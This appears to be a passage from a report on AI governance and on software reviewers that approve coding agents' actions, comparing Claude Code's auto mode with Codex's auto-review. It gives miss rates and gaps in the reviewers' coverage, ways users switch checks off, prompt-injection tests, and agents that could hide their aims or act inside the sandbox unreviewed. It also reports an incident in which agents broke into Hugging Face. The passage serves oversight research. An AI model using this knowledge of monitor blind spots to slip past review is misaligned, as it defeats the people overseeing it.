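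Rosenbacke and colleagues want evaluators to be paid from a shared fund, and a contract that lets an outsider halt a short published list of actions, such as starting a training run above a certain size. This could work without a new law at first. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York banks' clearing house examined its own members and suspended those that failed, and the law took over only later. The outsider also has to use this power. The Swiss regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years before the bank collapsed in 2023, but never used its strongest measure. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that these analogies don't prove the plan would work for AI.

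Laws so far mostly require openness. California, New York and the EU have begun to require developers to write and publish frameworks for catastrophic risk. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document for regulators in response. OpenAI's, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has sections on reporting serious incidents to outsiders and on approving changes to the framework itself. OpenAI (2026) says that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. The company is freer to change these than the practices the law requires.

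Illinois's SB 315 would add independent audits. An audit can reveal that a company skipped a step, but usually only after the work is done, and somebody else has to act on the findings. A voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September also provides for outside auditors, internal controls and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". Reporting duties such as those METR proposed after the Hugging Face attack would tell outsiders about near misses as well as disasters, but the reports could stop a run only if they arrived while it was still going and reached somebody with the power to halt it.

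Both companies said they loosened their rules because a careful developer loses ground to a careless one, and none of these checks removes that problem. OpenAI's latest proposal is meant to address it. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a post by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developers would agree on a series of thresholds and show at each one that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. If rivals followed the same rules, neither company could cite a careless competitor as a reason to relax its own. As of 1 December, the proposal did not specify where the first threshold would lie or what a developer would have to do to pass it.

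## Handing approval of AI agents' actions to software

People at Anthropic and OpenAI still decide whether to train or release a model, but both companies have begun to let software approve the many small actions their models take while working. Their reports on this change are the fullest evidence so far on the last claim in the 2012 argument, that most steps may have to run automatically.

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents, which edit a programmer's files and run commands on the programmer's computer. Most of this is harmless, but one wrong command can delete a company's data or publish its passwords. Both products therefore relied on a procedural safeguard. Before a risky action, the agent showed the user what it was about to do and waited for permission.

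### Approving almost everything

Users approved 93 per cent of Claude Code's requests for permission to act, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's later article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97 per cent. Anthropic attributes the high approval rate to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they review a long series of mostly harmless requests.

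A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless, because if 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfectly careful person would approve 97. To find out how people respond to a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused. Auto mode, the software reviewer that Anthropic was about to make standard, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

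The testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain the drop, but the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Anthropic had a product to launch, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Programmers protecting their own work may do much better than 13.6 per cent, but they would have to do more than six times as well to match the software.

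Testers would have added little to auto mode as a second check because they missed most of the commands it missed. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, or about 5 per cent, so adding them would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

Many users had also stopped answering the requests. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission checks switched off. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without asking, and many of these rules cover almost any command. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern among OpenAI's own staff. A sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python", although a program written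 in Python can do nearly anything. One settings file always allowed a command that starts another Codex agent with its checks off.

These are workarounds in the sense of the 2012 argument. An agent that stops for approval every few minutes can't work overnight, and a programmer who has approved hundreds of harmless requests has little reason to expect the next one to be harmful.

### Two replacements for the person

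Auto mode and Codex's equivalent, auto-review, both combine fixed rules with a learned reviewer. The table draws on the two companies' documentation.

| | Auto mode (Claude Code) | Auto-review (Codex) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Reading files, and editing files in the project folder | Whatever the sandbox already allows |
| Fixed limits | "Deny" rules written by the user or employer | A sandbox enforced by the operating system, with network access off by default |
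| Goes to the reviewer | Nearly everything else, such as most commands and web requests | Requests to do something outside the sandbox |
| What the reviewer receives | The user's messages and the agent's proposed actions | The same, plus the agent's visible comments and the results of its actions |
| When a person comes in | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | When the agent stops to ask, or after 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

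Anthropic's reviewer checks actions against a written list of things to block, including mass deletion of cloud storage, sending sensitive data outside the company, and merging code that no person has approved. It also judges what the user authorised. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code, and Claude tried to delete the shared copies as well as the user's own. Auto mode should block this because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. The agent then receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way.

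Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the reviewer because an agent might argue persuasively for a bad action. It also withholds the files and web pages the agent has read, since a stranger may have planted instructions in them. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer performed worse when it received this material. OpenAI's reviewer receives more of the context, which may help it understand an unusual request but also gives a misleading request more chances to succeed. Neither reviewer receives the agent's private reasoning.

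The sandbox greatly reduces how many actions Codex's reviewer has to judge. In OpenAI's illustration from its own use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses 7. After four of the refusals the agent finds a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stops to ask the user. Under the old arrangement the user would have received all 720 requests.

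Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026. According to its current documentation, auto mode is now also the default for interactive terminal sessions on nearly all accounts. At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments, because the reviewer may still allow some risky actions.

### How often the reviewers are wrong

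A reviewer can err by missing a dangerous action or by stopping a harmless one, which is a false alarm. Auto mode's reviewer has a quick first stage that flags anything doubtful and a slower second stage that rechecks only the flagged actions.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, real actions by Anthropic's staff | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
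| The same test, first stage alone | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Auto mode, 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not applicable |
| Auto mode, the testers' 1,053 planted commands | 11% | Not reported |
| Auto-review, invented cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 9.7% | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |

The 17 per cent figure comes from only nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly lie between about 9 and 30 per cent. The 52 cases also include only actions that somebody noticed, and nobody knows how the reviewer does on the rest. OpenAI's false-alarm rate counts a refusal as a mistake if the user had approved the action, but users approve nearly everything, so some of those refusals may have been right.

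Low error rates can still produce mostly false alarms when real danger is rare, as the arithmetic on Petrov's satellites showed. Suppose, with an invented number of dangerous actions, that 100 out of 100,000 are dangerous, and apply Anthropic's published rates:

- Dangerous actions that get through: 100 × 0.17 = 17
- Dangerous actions stopped: 100 − 17 = 83
- Harmless actions stopped: 99,900 × 0.004 ≈ 400

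The reviewer stops 483 actions, and 83 of those stops, roughly one in six, are justified. If only 10 of the 100,000 actions were dangerous, about one stop in fifty would be justified.

The first stage alone would let through only about 7 of the 100 dangerous actions, but it would stop nearly 8,500 harmless ones. Adding the second stage, as Anthropic does, lets through about 10 more dangerous actions but prevents about 8,100 false alarms. That is a sensible trade if a missed dangerous action does less than about 780 times as much harm as a false alarm. A company may lose its data to a dangerous action, while a false alarm usually only makes the agent try again, but false alarms add up over a session. At a rate of 8.5 per cent, an agent would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 actions, and the user would have to answer requests again. At 0.4 per cent, it would reach the limit after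 about 5,000 actions.

Anthropic compared real sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. The result is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, and because an AI model did the grading.

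Outside tests have had mixed results. The AI safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode with invented dangerous actions. The reviewer missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether instructions hidden in outside content could hijack the agents. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09 per cent succeeded with the checks off, so the models provided nearly all the protection. A reviewer made a clearer difference with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where 19 per cent of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.8 per cent with auto-review.

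The results were far worse on deliberately ambiguous requests. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81 per cent of the dangerous actions in a test of 128 such scenarios. Many of the risky changes were edits inside the project folder, which never go to the reviewer. Such ambiguous requests are presumably much rarer in ordinary use, so 81 per cent is not an estimate of the everyday miss rate. It does suggest that the reviewer is weakest where the user's wishes are unclear. Anthropic found the same weakness in most of the misses it examined, where the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it.

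### Would auto-review have stopped the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them without auto-review or its other production safeguards. In experiments it calls preliminary, OpenAI later ran auto-review on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each attempt tested. The filters OpenAI uses to block customers' hacking requests would also have flagged the agents' work as unsafe.

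The result for the filters means little because the agents' task was to hack simulated computers. A filter against hacking would have stopped the whole exercise, including the part OpenAI wanted. A useful safeguard would have had to allow attacks on the intended targets and block all others.

The result for auto-review is more relevant, and OpenAI released the product in April, before the attack, so it did not originally design the reviewer around this case. The result is still weak evidence. OpenAI chose the records and already knew which actions had turned out to matter. It does not report how many attempts it tested or how many harmless actions the reviewer would also have flagged, and a reviewer that flagged everything would have passed this test.

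A recording also can't show what the agents would have done after a refusal. Suppose that the reviewer misses 9.7 per cent of dangerous actions, as in OpenAI's earlier test, and that it stops an agent after three refusals in a row. The chance that an agent gets at least one of three dangerous actions through is:

1 − 0.903^3 ≈ 0.26

With 700 agents, that would be more than 180. The calculation assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of success, which overstates the agents' chances if the reviewer always refuses the same action. It also leaves out that these agents shared what they learned, which would improve their chances.

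Auto-review also checks only requests to go beyond the sandbox, so it would probably not have examined the agents' first notes to one another, which they left on a server they had permission to use. The test would be more convincing if an independent group ran the reviewer over all the records, including those of harmless actions, or repeated the test live in a sealed environment.

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have raised the alarm before the breach, based on the same kind of retrospective test. In this monitoring, a second model checks an agent's written reasoning and actions for signs of cheating, deception or attempts to get round safeguards. Since July, OpenAI has been extending the monitoring to training and testing, and aims to cover all work in which a model can use tools.

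Reading an AI agent's reasoning may reveal a bad intention behind an action that looks innocent, while a reviewer that judges only actions can block a harmful one whatever the agent has written. Judging actions becomes more important if reasoning becomes less informative. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra describes a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", according to Gizmodo, and The Stack reports that Britain's AI Security Institute also found the model's reasoning harder to monitor.

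### Watching a machine that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's judgement with too little scrutiny. If a software reviewer approves 99 requests in 100 and rarely causes trouble, users may stop checking what the agent does. They may also give it longer and riskier tasks, which both companies encourage. In Anthropic's experiment, testers let through 86 per cent of dangerous commands and auto mode's reviewer let through 11 per cent. If people then let agents attempt about eight times as many dangerous actions, about as many would get through as before.

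The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. Designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they did not know how to automate, which are often the hardest. They also expect the operator to watch the machine, although even a motivated person cannot closely watch something that hardly ever changes for more than about half an hour. An operator who seldom does the work by hand also loses the skill needed to take over.

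Auto mode calls on a person after repeated blocks, when the case is likely to be confusing and the person may not have looked at the session for hours. The best defense of auto mode is that the older arrangement had already failed. Testers who had to approve every command were not paying close attention either, and their performance fell during a session while the software's stayed level. Automation bias is a good reason to doubt that an occasional human check will catch what the software misses, but it does little to justify a return to constant approval requests.

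How software asks for approval may matter more than how often it asks. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3 per cent of requests to approve single actions. Users presumably reject many of those plans because of poor quality rather than danger. Still, people evidently read plans, which give them a better chance of noticing that an agent has misunderstood the task.

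### When the reviewer makes the agent's mistake

Claude reviews Claude's actions, and an OpenAI model reviews Codex's. If an agent and its reviewer were trained on similar data, they may misunderstand a request in the same way, which would be a common-cause failure. There is little direct evidence on this. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) notes that language models used as judges can favour work like their own. Anthropic's finding about consent is also suggestive, because a vague instruction that leads the agent to go too far can lead the reviewer to approve the action.

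Hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer reduces the problem because the reviewer has to reach its own conclusion. The Anthropic monitor that would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in had no such protection. Using another company's model as the reviewer might help more, but neither company has published a comparison.

A reviewer can also work as intended and still fail because its designers made a conceptual error. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that current reviewers are built on such an error, because they judge the text of a command rather than its effects. The paper's example is a standard command that clears out temporary files before rebuilding a program. A settings file in the project determines what the command deletes, so the same command may delete temporary files in one project and the program's entire source code in another.

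Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool destroyed a project's files, and a harmless version of each. Six existing systems, including auto mode, allowed harm in 35 to 94 per cent of the dangerous tasks. The researchers' own system first runs each command in a copy of the project with no network access, gives the reviewer a short report of what changed, and undoes the changes if the reviewer refuses. It allowed harm in 7.8 per cent of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

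Wu and colleagues designed both the tasks and the winning system. They also ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its reviewer, so their figures don't measure Anthropic's product as sold. Their point about effects still holds. Anthropic tells its reviewer to judge the real impact of an action, and now also shows it whether a project contains unsaved work before a command that might discard that work. Running a command before judging it works only if software can undo the effects, and software can't undo a payment or an email.

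OpenAI does not claim that auto-review would catch a model that hid its aims. Trębacz and colleagues warn that such a model could make its requests look harmless or do the damage inside the sandbox, where auto-review does not check its actions. In their tests, they also found cases where the reviewer could be misled into approving commands.

### Switching off the check

Users of either product can choose a mode without the automated reviewer, and false alarms give them a reason to do so. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) warns that people frustrated by repeated wrong refusals may disable a safeguard or give the agent broader permissions. When OpenAI built an AI reviewer for finished code, it similarly judged that people bypass a check that is slow or noisy, so it accepted that the reviewer would find somewhat fewer faults in return for fewer false alarms.

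The people a safeguard restrains also influence how strict it is. Auto mode's miss rate is higher after the second stage partly to keep users from switching the checks off. A more lenient reviewer may well prevent more harm than a stricter one that few people used. The published miss rate therefore reflects what users will tolerate as well as what the technology can do.

Making the software reviewer the default should help, because people tend to keep default settings (status quo bias). An employer can also prevent its staff from choosing a mode with no checks. The employer may then be tempted to skip the checks, since it may also want the work to go faster, as the people who controlled the Minuteman launch codes did.

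### Dividing the work

Fixed locks suit conditions that software can test directly and that should have the same answer every time, such as whether a security test can reach the internet or whether a grader receives a model's reasoning. For actions that must never run, Anthropic advises companies to use a deny rule rather than rely on the learned reviewer. A deny rule acts before the reviewer, and no later approval can override it. It also stays in force when a user has switched off the other checks. Locks work best when they limit what an agent can reach, such as a network or a folder, because nobody can list every harmful command in advance.

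Learned reviewers suit large numbers of varied actions where the right answer depends on what the user asked for, provided that something else limits the damage from a miss. A reviewer that misses 17 per cent of dangerous actions is much better than no check, but a poor choice as the only protection for a company's main database. OpenAI's rules for its own staff combine fixed rules with a reviewer. Codex can connect to expected internet addresses, is blocked from unwanted ones, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones, which are the only group that requires judgement.

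People should keep the decisions that are rare, hard to reverse, or dependent on facts the software doesn't have. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. People should also decide whether to restart a test after a break-in, and write the rules that locks and reviewers apply. If they are asked to make too many decisions, they will become as inattentive as the testers.

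Somebody also has to check the reviewer. Planting dangerous commands, as Anthropic did with its testers, measures the miss rate much more efficiently than reading a random sample of approved actions. In the worked example, 17 of about 99,500 approved actions are dangerous, so a random sample of 100 would include one less than 2 per cent of the time. A company could plant commands every week to check both the software and the people who approve exceptions, although this would test only for dangers that somebody had already thought of.
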